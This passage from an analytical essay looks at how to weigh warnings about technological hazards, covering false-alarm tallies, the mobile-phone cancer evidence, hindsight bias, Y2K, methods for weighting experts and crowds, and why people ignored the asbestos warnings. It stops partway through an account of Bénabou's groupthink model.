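The 88 cases are a sample of accusations of false alarm, most of them from a handful of books by people who thought governments were over-regulating. So even if every score were correct, the result would not show that only 4 in 88 warnings, or about 5%, are false. It measures how well those accusations stand up under a strict definition, and it weakens the case of the critics, who had called global warming and damage to the ozone layer false alarms. But it does not support the chapter's broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", because the researchers did not count missed warnings.

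The definition also excludes every alarm on which regulators did not act. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many British parents into refusing the vaccine, but it does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason. The category contains some real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, so it would be wrong to add all 11 cases to the false alarms.

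A decision-maker weighing a new warning needs to know what share of all warnings are false, including those regulators didn't act on. Suppose regulators receive 1,000 warnings, of which 600 are false, and act on 200 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. Only 9% of their interventions are mistaken, even though 60% of the warnings are false. A low rate of mistaken regulation may just mean that regulators demand a lot of evidence, in which case they will also have missed many true warnings (200 in this example).

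The number of false alarms is also uncertain because the researchers could not settle some cases. If every case in the "jury is still out" category and every unregulated alarm proved false, the number would rise from 4 to 47 of the 88, or 53%, though nobody should expect that.

### Mobile phones, scored again

More evidence has since come in on mobile phones, one of the 32 open cases. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, most reviews had found no danger from using a phone for less than ten years, but few studies covered longer use. Researchers who pooled data from the Nordic countries and Britain had found more gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on the side of the head where people had held their phones for at least ten years.

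In 2024 a review commissioned by the WHO closed much of that gap. Eleven investigators from ten countries analysed 63 studies from 1994 to 2022 and found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used them for more than a decade, according to the South China Morning Post's *No link between mobile phones and brain cancer, WHO review confirms*. Brain cancer had not become more common as mobile phones spread. Ken Karipidis of ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, led the review. He said in an ARPANSA statement (2024) that it drew on far more data than IARC had when it classified radio waves as a possible cause of cancer. ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence that mobile phones are not associated with cancer* (2025) reports that a second review led by Karipidis found no association with leukaemia, lymphoma, or cancers of the thyroid and mouth.

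Some still consider the question open. Microwave News' *Decoding New WHO–ICNIRP Cancer Review* (2024) objects that many of the reviewers have close ties to ICNIRP, the commission that writes international exposure guidelines. The ASCO Post's *Mobile Phones May Not Be Linked to Brain Cancer, WHO-Backed Study Finds* notes that IARC's "possibly carcinogenic" label still stood when the first review appeared. In 2025, a separate WHO-commissioned review of animal experiments, by Meike Mevissen and colleagues, reported strong evidence that radio waves cause gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats.

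The rat results do not settle the question for people, as the saccharin case showed. The reviewers' ties are a reason to check their choices, but they can't explain why brain cancer rates stayed flat while billions of people took up the technology. A large risk now looks very unlikely, though a small one, or one that takes several decades to appear, is harder to rule out. That is probably enough for "high confidence" on the scale Hansen and Tickner used, so the case should no longer count as undecided.

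Whether the mobile phone warning counts as a false alarm depends on how a government responded, even though the evidence is the same. Most governments only gave advice, which would make it an unregulated alarm and leave the count of false alarms at four. Belgium, however, banned the sale of mobile phones designed for children under seven, and the chapter defines a ban on a harmless product as a false alarm, which would bring the count to five.

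### Hindsight

Anyone who scores an old warning is prone to hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave students a short description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a different account of how the war ended. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

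| Outcome | Average probability from students who were told no outcome | Average probability from students who were told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students thought the facts had pointed towards whichever ending they had read. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 would raise a probability from 34% to 57%, but these students knew no more than the first group about the situation before the war.

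In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as they thought other students who did not know it would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. He and Ruth Beyth also asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

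Hindsight bias is a bigger threat to the hallmarks than to Mazur's count of 18 and 13, which it does not directly affect because the count depends on what later research found. Old newspapers can establish who first raised an alarm, but a coder has to judge whether the research behind it was "normal", and may be more generous if they know the warning was true. The usual remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the outcome code the features from documents written before it. Hindsight also makes people unfair to those who raised or acted on false alarms. Once scientists knew how saccharin affects rats, the warning label looked foolish, although the evidence available in 1977 had not changed.

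### Harms that never came because people acted

Some warnings look like false alarms because people heeded them and prevented the harm. The ozone layer is an easy case to judge, because governments restricted the chemicals responsible and scientists understand the chemistry well enough to say what would have happened otherwise. In other cases, that is much harder to work out.

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the example people argue about most. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. Specialists warned that banks, power stations and other essential systems could fail. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and correcting the faults. Very little went wrong when the day came, though the Pentagon lost data from some of its spy satellites for several days, and a hospital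 computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted, since countries and small businesses that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Defenders of the effort reply that the less prepared relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for more careful customers. They also point out that some test systems failed when engineers set their clocks forward.

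Both sides would expect a quiet New Year in places that had prepared, so it is almost no evidence of who is right. The places that had not prepared are more informative. Suppose they had a 90% chance of escaping serious trouble if the danger was exaggerated and a 45% chance if it was grave, allowing for the help they got from other people's repairs. Their escape would then have a likelihood ratio of 45/90, or 0.5, and would lower the odds that the danger was grave from 1:1 to 1:2.

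These numbers are invented, but they lead to a reasonable reading of the dispute. The Y2K fault was real, and the warning that unrepaired programs would fail was true. The predictions of widespread breakdown were probably too pessimistic. How Y2K should count in a tally of past warnings therefore depends on which claim you score.

### What odds to start from

Of the two studies, only Mazur's yields usable starting odds. Given its small sample and some disputed verdicts, a range of about 1:2 to 3:1 seems fair, or a probability between one-third and three-quarters. This range applies to warnings like the ones he studied, which claimed that a technology already in use harmed people's health and had become public controversies. If scientists at a recognised institution raised the alarm, the upper part of the range is more appropriate. But starting there already takes account of the source, so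 considering it again when judging the people giving the warning would count it twice.

The odds could be quite different for a warning that has not become a public controversy. Editors and campaigners may ignore many weak claims, which would make the average unpublicised warning less likely to be true. They may also miss sound warnings that are dull or that a company has kept quiet. Nobody has counted either group, so any figure would be a guess.

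A more serious problem is that Mazur counted a warning as true if the threat to health was real, even if it was much less severe than the warner said. The corn blight and acid rain cases show that a real threat can turn out far milder than predicted. If one real hazard in ten turned out as grave as the most alarming prediction about it (a made-up fraction, since neither study measured it), the starting probability for such a prediction would be 58% × 0.1, or about 6%.

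This matters most for a technology with no close precedent, where the feared harm is also larger than anything in the record. One person may compare it with past health hazards and start at 58%, while another may compare it with past predictions of catastrophe and start at 6%. If both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the first will end at 93% and the second at 38%. They can't use historical studies to determine which comparison is right. For human extinction, the gravest harm, the record would contain no warnings that came true, whatever the odds, because nobody would be left to add one.

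In such a case, it is best to consider the decision at both ends of the range. If a measure is worth taking even at a 10% chance of harm, the two people can agree to take it without settling which starting estimate was right. If it is worth taking only at 60%, their disagreement matters, and they will have to look harder at the mechanism and at the people who dispute it.

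## Judging the people who warn and the experts who disagree

A decision-maker who cannot check the science behind a warning still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another without first becoming an expert. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Each can help but fails in some common situations.

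### What a layperson can learn about the source

A layperson usually can't tell whether a specialist's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, but she can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. But polish is easy to mistake for knowledge, and a well-coached witness sounds fluent whether or not she is right. Boisjoly, who admitted on the Challenger call that he couldn't quantify his concern, would have done badly on this test.

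Degrees, posts and good references show that established people in a field consider someone competent. Goldman points out that these credentials rest on agreement, because a field certifies people who have learned its methods and accept its basic findings. Credentials are therefore less helpful for judging someone who warns that one of those findings is wrong.

Well-qualified experts may also know little about the specific question. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) describes how fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on the crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat, in March 1954, although the boat was outside the announced danger zone. A team of American physicians, including a blood specialist and the chief of the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, concluded that the men would recover within a month at most. Japanese physicians doubted it. One crewman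 died that September, and others later developed cancer or cirrhosis of the liver. The Americans were as well qualified as anyone, but researchers in both countries still knew little about this kind of exposure.

The physicians also came from the country that had exploded the bomb, which is a reason to look at interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may arise because companies pay to study the drugs they think most promising. People who warn have interests too, such as grants, book sales or a reputation for foresight. Evidence about interests is most useful when only one side has something to gain, and least useful when a whole field shares a bias, because the colleagues a layperson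 would consult share it too.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, especially when there were many possible wrong answers, must know something that others don't. That person can then vouch for others, such as students and colleagues. But a layperson can seldom find a track record when she needs one. Those who warn about a new technology may have made no other predictions that can be checked yet, or people may remember only the ones that came true.

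### A checklist from warnings that came true

In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to give decision-makers something more practical. As Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, they studied disasters that happened after people ignored an expert's warning. Their cases include Fukushima, New Orleans, and Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund, which a Boston accountant had warned about. From these they derived what they call the Cassandra coefficient, which has 24 factors in four components.

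| Component | Some of the questions it raises |
|---|---|
| The warning | Has such a thing ever happened before? Does it sound outlandish? Is there anything people could do about it? |
| The decision-makers | Can they follow the technical argument? Do so many people share responsibility that nobody feels it? |
| The person who warns | Is this a proven technical expert who works from data? Does an off-putting personality get in the way? |
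| The critics | Do they have a personal or professional stake? Are they experts themselves? |

Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, notes that Clarke and Eddy want an analyst to weigh the coefficient's factors by judgement and expressly reject a formula for calculating it.

The checklist's main weakness is selection bias, because it is based on warnings that came true. If 60% of vindicated warners had off-putting personalities and 60% of mistaken warners did too, personality would be irrelevant. If 80% of mistaken warners did, the likelihood ratio would be 0.75, and an off-putting personality should slightly lower the odds that a warner is right. Many of the factors also concern why people ignore a warning, not whether it is true.

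*Book review*, a critical 2018 assessment by a professional investor, raises this problem from experience. Clarke and Eddy praise someone who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008, but the reviewer says that thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with a company, and that those who are wrong look much like those who are right. The reviewer also tried the checklist on the Madoff case, one of the book's own success stories. The person who warned scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and its critics low, so the reviewer would have given the case fairly low priority, which is a poor result for the checklist. The reviewer concedes that Clarke and Eddy would probably have scored some factors differently, but a checklist that relies on judgement offers no way to settle who scored them correctly.

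Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of Clarke's article, argued in a comment that if he set up a blog for every major city and predicted a severe economic downturn on each, he would be right about a few cities and deserve no credit. A decision-maker should therefore ask for everything a person has predicted and consider how many other people were making predictions.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

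The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a way to give experts a track record in a single sitting, which *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes. An analyst asks the experts the questions of real interest, along with questions about perhaps ten quantities from their own field. The experts don't know the true values of these quantities, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

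If the expert judges uncertainty well, about one true value in ten should fall outside the ranges. With ten questions, such an expert would miss three or more only 7% of the time, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The analyst turns a probability of this kind into an accuracy score. A second score is higher for narrower ranges, because a range from 5% to 10% is more useful than one from 3% to 90%. The analyst multiplies the two scores and weights each expert in proportion to the result, but gives no weight to an expert whose accuracy score is below a cut-off.

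In an invented example, three engineers estimate the chance that a new kind of dam will leak badly within ten years. The analyst sets the cut-off at 0.05.

| | Misses out of ten | Accuracy score | Score for narrow ranges | Weight | Chance of a bad leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 82% | 60% |
| Engineer B | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 18% | 20% |
| Engineer C | 5 | 0.002 | 3 | 0 | 5% |

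A simple average of their answers is 28%, but the weighted average is 53%. Engineer A was the only one alarmed and gave the widest ranges, but A's answer gets the most weight because A is the best judge of what he or she doesn't know. (Cooke's actual accuracy score also checks how the true values fall around the middle estimates, which this example leaves out.) In practice, experts' accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands, while their scores for narrow ranges differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

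Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies of this kind from 2006 onwards. Only 133 of the 516 experts, about a quarter, passed a conventional statistical test of accuracy. The researchers weighted the experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions, then tested those weights on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted combinations were on average slightly less accurate than the equally weighted ones.

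To check whether the best experts had merely been lucky, they also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 studies, rather than the two or three expected if luck explained the differences.

Cooke has an interest in his own method, but others can repeat these checks. The weights themselves are a more practical worry, because they can be unstable with so few test questions. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight, but for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analysts used.

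The method is also hard to apply to the warnings where it would be most useful. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it fairly demanding. It works best when there are test questions with known answers that are close to the real question. For example, scientists estimating the toxicity of a new chemical in people have related measurements to draw on. No such answers exist for a technology with no precedent, and Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on how people behave. A decision-maker can still ask the warner and the critics for several predictions about the next year or two, with ranges, and score them against what happens.

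### How many experts a majority is worth

Goldman argues that a hundred experts don't necessarily outweigh five who disagree with them, because some of the hundred may only be repeating others. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, and the same is true of people who pass on a rumour.

He shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that one expert, Ames, accepts a claim, and then a colleague, Burke, accepts it too. The extra evidence from Burke is the likelihood ratio

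**P(Burke agrees, given that Ames does and the claim is true) / P(Burke agrees, given that Ames does and the claim is false)**

If Burke always follows Ames, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. If Burke follows Ames only 40% of the time, but equally often whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Burke's agreement adds evidence only if she had some chance of catching a mistake by Ames, for example by running her own experiment or checking Ames's reasons for flaws.

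Most real experts are somewhere between followers and independent witnesses. Statistics offers a rough way to discount them. If *n* experts are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Averaging experts' judgments tends to cancel only their independent errors, so a hundred experts who share some errors count as fewer than a hundred. They count as a hundred if *r*, the correlation between their errors, is 0, and as one if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.3, the effective number is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100/30.7, or about 3. Adding another 900 experts would barely change this, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

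The scientists behind the bomb test that injured the Lucky Dragon's crew, for example, shared a mistake that consulting more of them would not have corrected. The explosion was twice as powerful as any of them had predicted. According to Waldman, they had overlooked a key part of the chain reaction.

Even experts who start out independent can develop this kind of dependence by talking to one another. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025) gives the standard example of a wise crowd, the villagers at a county fair whose median guess of an ox's weight was surprisingly close. It also cites the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, who showed that a group can lose this advantage if some members have too much influence. Suppose a hundred people make independent guesses and then talk until they settle on one figure, a weighted average in which one prominent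 person's guess counts for half and the other 99 share the rest equally. That figure is only about as reliable as the average of four independent guesses.

The same discount applies to the minority. Ten people who warn of a danger may have trained in the same laboratory or rely on the same computer model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.2 independent experts. But five people who reached the warning separately, with a correlation of 0.1, count as 3.6, slightly more than the hundred experts above. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent.

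Nobody will know exactly how correlated the experts' judgments are, so it is best to try several values. It also helps to ask people how they reached their view. A signature on an open letter adds little if the letter persuaded the signer, but more if the signer had tried to refute the argument and failed, or had other evidence. At Thiokol, for instance, Thompson's bench test gave a reason to worry about cold that did not depend on the record of damaged seals.

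### Whether the majority has examined the warning

A decision-maker can ask experts who reject a warning which step of the mechanism they think is wrong, to find out whether they have examined it. Those who have can usually name a step, while those who have not tend to call the whole idea far-fetched.

The next thing to check is whether the step they dispute belongs to their field. Suppose someone warns that a new pesticide will destroy a fishery. A chemist can judge whether the pesticide will last long enough to reach the sea, a marine biologist whether it would kill young fish, and an economist how much farmers are likely to buy. If a hundred chemists call the warning absurd because they doubt that farmers will buy much of the pesticide, they are laypeople on the point in dispute. But if they say that the pesticide breaks down in a day, that is strong evidence against the warning.

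Waldman argues more broadly that experts in one part of a technology often understand much less than the whole policy problem, and that we can be certain only that those who advise officials won the competition for access to them. The same question arises for surveys of AI researchers, who may know how to build a system without knowing what it will do to society.

A poll of experts reflects who chose to enter their field as well as what they have learned in it. People who think a technology is dangerous may avoid working on it, and people who study its dangers probably thought them serious before they began.

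### Surprisingly popular answers

Ordinary votes can't identify cases in which the majority is wrong. To find such cases, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people what they think the answer is and what share of others will give each answer. The organisers then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their test questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because they knew it as a large historic city in that state, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no mostly knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. Almost everybody therefore predicted a very high yes vote. The actual yes vote was lower, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

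The researchers use a simple model to explain why this should work. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but not which applies, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If the actual vote is 60%, below the predictions, Philadelphia is not the capital, even though most people said it was. The researchers also proved that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, because two questions with opposite answers can produce the same votes and confidence levels.

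The method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by 14% on general knowledge. In the art study, professionals knew that few works sell for high prices, so each tended to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

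Prelec concluded, in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". This is harder to apply to warnings, because they are about the future and the method has done less well at forecasting. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on American sports and the 2018 US elections. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with figures from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

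| Who made the predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football: top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections: all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections: top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Elections: people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
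| Basketball: mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method helped a little among people who were knowledgeable, though the margins are small enough to be due to chance. It did worst among people who wrongly thought they were knowledgeable. An earlier football test had looked more promising until Lee, Danileiko and Vi found a coding error in their work. After the correction, the method had predicted 170 of 256 games correctly, not 174, which was slightly fewer than a majority vote of the same people.

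It can also fail badly when a minority holds a false belief that outsiders rarely encounter. A reader's comment quoted in *Surprising Popularity*, a blog post about the method, gives the example of whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose that 10% of people believe it does and correctly expect 10% to agree, while the other 90% expect only 2% to believe it. The average prediction is then 2.8%, but 10% answer "yes", so the method wrongly picks "yes". A close-knit group of warners could produce the same result if their colleagues underestimated how many of them there were.

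Finally, respondents must not already know how others have answered. If a survey has reported that 15% of a field fears a disaster, people will predict 15%, and the actual share won't look surprising. The method is therefore most useful early on, in a private poll of people who know the subject. Its result is better treated as a reason to examine the minority's evidence than as a verdict.

### Disagreement between equals

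Sometimes the experts on both sides are equally able and have studied the same evidence. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers and disagree about how peers should respond when they reach different conclusions. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45.

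Those who favour conciliation say that both people should become much less confident, because each is equally likely to have made a mistake. Neither can cite their own calculation as a reason to stay confident, because that calculation is what is in doubt. On this view, an expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 60% and a peer who puts it at 20% should both move towards the middle.

Those who favour holding firm say a person should believe what the evidence supports. If one friend added up the bill correctly, the other's mistake doesn't change the total. They also say conciliation seems to undermine itself, because many able philosophers reject it and so its supporters should become less confident in it. The difficulty with holding firm is that the friend who added wrongly feels just as sure. Many philosophers take a position in between, treating a peer's disagreement as one piece of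 evidence to weigh with the rest.

A decision-maker outside the field has no calculation of her own to defend, so she has more reason to give both experts weight. But averaging their figures can be a mistake, even when they agree. Suppose two experts each start at odds of 1:9, then run separate experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. Both arrive at 50%, so their average is also 50%. But together the two experiments have a likelihood ratio of 81, which gives odds of 9:1, or 90%. If both experts had relied on the same experiment, 50% would be right. She needs to find out what evidence each figure rests on before she combines the two.

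She should also collect the experts' figures before they confer, because agreement reached through discussion is no longer independent evidence. If they still disagree after a long discussion, she should not assume that one side is stubborn or dishonest. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) shows that even people who start with the same beliefs and follow Bayes' rule perfectly can end up with different beliefs if they can't tell errors in the messages they receive from real differences in the evidence.

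### What a dismissal is worth

An invented example shows how to weigh a warning's source together with the disagreement among experts. A chemist warns that a new flame retardant will poison a region's groundwater. Based on the record of similar warnings, the starting odds that the warning is right are 1:9, a probability of 10%.

She is a specialist, her earlier predictions have held up, and she has nothing to gain. Suppose that 40% of true warnings of this kind come from sources as strong as she is, and only 20% of false ones do. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 2:9, or about 18%. (Mazur's finding that scientists' warnings proved true more than twice as often as other people's compares the shares that were true, so it is not itself a likelihood ratio.)

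Most of her peers then dismiss the warning. They are busy, the claim is unfamiliar, and few of them study groundwater, so there is an 80% chance that they would dismiss it even if it were true. If it were false, the chance would be 95%. The likelihood ratio of the dismissal is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and the calculation becomes:

**1:9 × 2 × 0.84 ≈ 1.7:9, or about 16%**

The dismissal lowered the probability only from 18% to 16%. It would have mattered far more if her peers had checked her measurements. Suppose, after a careful check, they would reject a true warning 20% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. Their rejection would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.22, and the probability would fall from 18% to about 5%.

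The example treats the dismissal as a single piece of evidence. If thirty peers had dismissed the warning and the decision-maker multiplied the odds by 0.84 for each of them, her estimate of the probability would fall to about 0.1%. That would be right only if each peer had judged the warning independently, and people who dismiss a claim in passing are often repeating each other's opinions.

Now suppose the chemist proves that none of her peers read her paper and that they would have dismissed it whatever it said. The likelihood ratio of their dismissal becomes 1, so the probability goes back up to 18%, but no higher. Supporters of a warning often show that its critics were careless or afraid for their grants, and feel that this makes the warning more credible than it was before anyone criticised it. This is a mistake, because explaining away a dismissal only removes evidence against the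 warning.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. If they show that the chemist craves attention and would have raised the alarm whether or not the groundwater was in danger, her warning no longer counts as evidence. With the original dismissal still counted, the probability of danger drops to about 9%, close to where it started. Showing that the water is safe would still require testing it.

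## Why people ignore warnings that threaten a present gain

Knowing why people dismiss a warning helps in working out what might change their minds, though it does not settle whether the warning is true. A warning about a technology often asks people to give up a profit, a job or a convenience. Some of them believe the warning but carry on because they gain from doing so. Others form a motivated belief, meaning that they come to think the danger is small partly because it is more profitable or comfortable to think so.

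Suppose a factory owner pollutes a river but gives his own family bottled water. He probably believes the warnings about the river, so more evidence won't change what he does, though a fine might. An owner who lets his children swim in the river probably thinks it is safe. A fine might stop him too, but he will think it unjust and lobby against it, and he won't look for dangers that don't yet carry a fine.

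### Delayed harm and shared costs

People who fully understand a danger can still profit by carrying on. In an invented example, five firms take clean water from a lake and empty their waste into it. Each firm saves £1 million by leaving this year's waste untreated. In thirty years, each firm's waste from this year will do £10 million of damage, shared equally among all five firms.

A firm that can earn 5% a year on its money needs to set aside only £2.3 million now to cover a £10 million cost in thirty years. It therefore treats that cost as equal to £2.3 million today, which is called discounting.

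| When the damage comes and who pays | Firm's saving | Firm's own cost in today's money | Does polluting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, and the polluter pays for all of it | £1 million | £10 million | No |
| In thirty years, and the polluter pays for all of it | £1 million | £2.3 million | No |
| At once, and the polluter pays a fifth | £1 million | £2 million | No |
| In thirty years, and the polluter pays a fifth | £1 million | £0.46 million | Yes |

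Polluting is profitable for a firm only because the damage is both delayed and shared. But the other four firms reason the same way, so each firm ends up paying a fifth of the damage from all five, or £2.3 million in today's money. Every firm is £1.3 million worse off than if they had all treated their waste. Yet a firm that stopped polluting alone would give up £1 million to save itself £0.46 million. A rule that binds all five firms would solve the problem, as would charging each polluter more than £0.54 million a year.

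Real cases are often more lopsided. A manager who expects to leave in five years may give no weight to harm in thirty. If the damage fell on villagers around the lake instead of the firms, the firms would lose nothing by polluting, however soon it came. (Discounting is also easier to defend for money than for deaths, because money set aside now can grow to pay a later bill but can't bring anyone back.)

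The European Environment Agency describes the same imbalance in the preface to *Late lessons from early warnings*. The costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread more widely. In the agency's case studies, lack of political will seemed to matter even more than lack of trusted information.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found that the particles were jagged and sharp, like glass. According to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the agency's collection, officials ignored her report and two similar ones by women inspectors in 1909 and 1910, though nobody had refuted them.

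| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Deane reports that asbestos dust is harmful |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers; a British inquiry leaves asbestos out of its causes of industrial disease |
| 1930 | A British government study finds asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of workers employed for 20 years or more |
| 1931 | Britain regulates dust in parts of asbestos manufacturing |
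| 1955 | The epidemiologist Richard Doll finds ten times the expected risk of lung cancer in workers exposed for 20 years or more |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen |
| 1969 | Britain updates its rules, with a dust limit that takes no account of cancer |
| 1998 | Britain adopts a ban on all asbestos, which takes effect the next year |

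The delay between exposure to asbestos and illness is unusually long. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. At an annual discount rate of 5%, a cost 40 years away is valued today at only 14% of its full amount.

The makers also bore little of the harm, most of which fell on workers, their families, the health service, insurers and the owners of buildings. Profits at Turner Brothers, which had a large asbestos factory in Rochdale, rose strongly after 1947 and peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965. The company paid widows of men with asbestosis about £1 a week, an arrangement that had hardly changed since the 1930s. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules before 1969.

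The asbestos companies did eventually have to pay. Johns Manville, the world's biggest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, to deal with claims against it. In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion. By then, most of the managers who had made the early decisions must have retired. Gee and Greenberg also cite a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the country some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in costs.

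People are still dying from exposures in that period. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma in 2024. There were around 2,500 a year in the 2010s, about ten times as many as in the early 1970s. Lung cancer and asbestosis bring the total to around 5,000 deaths a year, according to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026).

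Profit and companies' efforts to suppress evidence explain only part of the delay. The disease's long latency also made the danger hard to prove. By the time researchers could measure the effects of the old dust levels, factories had become cleaner, and people could say that present levels were safe. Montague Murray, the doctor who saw the first reported case, told the 1906 inquiry that firms now took considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Nobody could test his claim for another 20 to 40 years, and by then someone else could make the same argument about newer factories. Smoking later obscured the link with lung cancer.

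Some people outside the asbestos industry also opposed a ban. In 1967, the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that outlawing asbestos in all circumstances would be ludicrous, because asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos did protect buildings from fire and improve brakes, but the journal badly underestimated the deaths from it. The journal also said asbestos was often irreplaceable, although oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s.

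The workers' own attitude is harder to explain in terms of harm passed on to others, because their own lungs were at risk. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. The workers were judging the risk from the survivors, since the colleagues who had died were not at the party. Deane had described this mistake in 1898. The workers also needed their jobs, and believing that the factory was safe would have made it easier to stay.

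### How denial spreads

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a mathematical model of how people in this position can talk themselves out of bad news, and why they may all do it together. In his model, several people share a project, such as a bank's new line of business. Each person either puts effort into it (*e* = 1) or does not (*e* = 0), and finally receives

**U = θ[αe + (1 − α)e′]**

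Here *e′* is the average effort of the others, and θ is the value of the project. If θ is negative, effort does damage. A share α of each person's result depends on their own effort, and the remaining 1 − α depends on the others' effort. Effort is also a burden in itself.

The model runs as follows:

1. Everyone sees the same news about whether θ is high or low.
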